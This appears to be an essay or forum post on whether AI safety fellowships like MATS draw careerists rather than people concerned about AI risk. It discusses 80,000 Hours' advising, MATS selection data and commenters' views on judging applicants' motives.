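Some people in AI safety don't want more newcomers because they fear that fellowships now attract people who mainly want an impressive line on a CV. This is a different problem from having no link to EA, though the two are easy to confuse. A programmer with no link to EA might work on AI safety because a film scared her, while someone who ran an EA group at university might want MATS for the prestige.

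80,000 Hours has a practical reason to prefer people without EA ties. According to the FAQ, it can help them more because they haven't yet heard the basic arguments and have nobody else in the field to ask. When people want to work on AI risk but are less altruistic, 80,000 Hours says it considers only whether helping them would do more good than the next best use of its time. It therefore has no reason to discourage them from using its website, but its advisers may turn them down.

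Simon Lermen, who took part in the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts, thinks the fellowship should be pickier about motives. In the eighth cohort, he met people who seemed never to have thought much about whether AI could cause human extinction. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, has said that by the end of the programme half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might do so. Lermen found this "somewhat true", though he thought most of the people he met were very concerned.

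He suggests that MATS say plainly on its website that AI could kill everyone, which might discourage people who see MATS as a step towards a PhD or a well-paid job at an AI company. He would also like applicants to answer basic questions, such as why a system might come to seek power, without using the internet or an AI.

One commenter who disagreed with Lermen said senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so they need people with strong technical skills. Someone can build a useful research tool out of curiosity or pride in the work, without believing that AI threatens humanity. Another commenter replied that people who don't care about the risk will usually drift towards whatever pays best or interests them most, which will seldom be safety research. MATS trains people early in their careers and can't control what they do next, so this commenter thought its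 best tool was choosing people with the right motives.

The second commenter is more convincing about what happens after the fellowship. A mentor can keep a skilled but indifferent fellow on a useful project for 12 weeks, but nobody can do so afterwards, and a fellow who learned to do excellent research might take those skills to a team that makes models more powerful. Lermen's questions wouldn't solve this, because they test whether applicants know the arguments, which an ambitious person could learn in a weekend.

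The MATS application question on ranking AI risks tests something similar. MATS found that most of the link between a good score and a place on a mentor's list came from earlier rounds. Among applicants who reached the final stage of the experimental research track, if one person in a pair had been listed by a mentor and the other had not, the score would identify the listed one about 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Years of involvement in AI safety did slightly worse, at about 57%. A newcomer who gets that far is therefore not at a great disadvantage.

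None of these numbers measures motive directly. Someone who cares deeply about AI risk but disagrees with MATS about which risks come first would get a low score, while someone interested mainly in career advancement could get a high one by having read the right articles. MATS concludes that the number of programmes people have joined is a poor measure of their commitment, because a count can't distinguish one serious involvement from several superficial ones. It suggests asking instead what they have built, published or contributed. Such evidence would be harder to fake, but would favour people who have had the time and money to do unpaid work.

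Three-quarters of earlier MATS alumni work in AI safety, so most fellows evidently don't use the program as a route to unrelated work. This doesn't settle whether they joined for altruistic or career reasons, since a safety job at a large AI company can appeal to a careerist as much as to an altruist.

There are no public figures on whether applicants from 80,000 Hours are more committed than others. They may well be, because most of its articles argue for choosing a career by how much good it does, and someone who only wants a credential has little reason to read them. People who arrive through the job board may skip the articles. Arden Koehler wants the website to keep teaching EA ideas and recommending the movement, although 80,000 Hours now concentrates on AI. One of Koehler's reasons is that AI is full of money and hype, which people resist better in a community that rewards them for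 doing the right thing. If that works, 80,000 Hours will improve newcomers' motives partly by bringing them closer to effective altruism.

Outsiders can also face prejudice unrelated to motives. A commenter on *new talent is coming to ai safety what happens next* had moved towards AI safety after more than 20 years in public health, much of it in government. Several people in the field had told them that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound to fit in. The commenter pointed out that public health workers constantly make decisions about new problems with too little information. People in AI safety have to do the same. Wilhelm had spent just as long in government and still found a fellowship, but if 80,000 Hours wants to send more people like him, it may have to persuade the programmes as well as the applicants.
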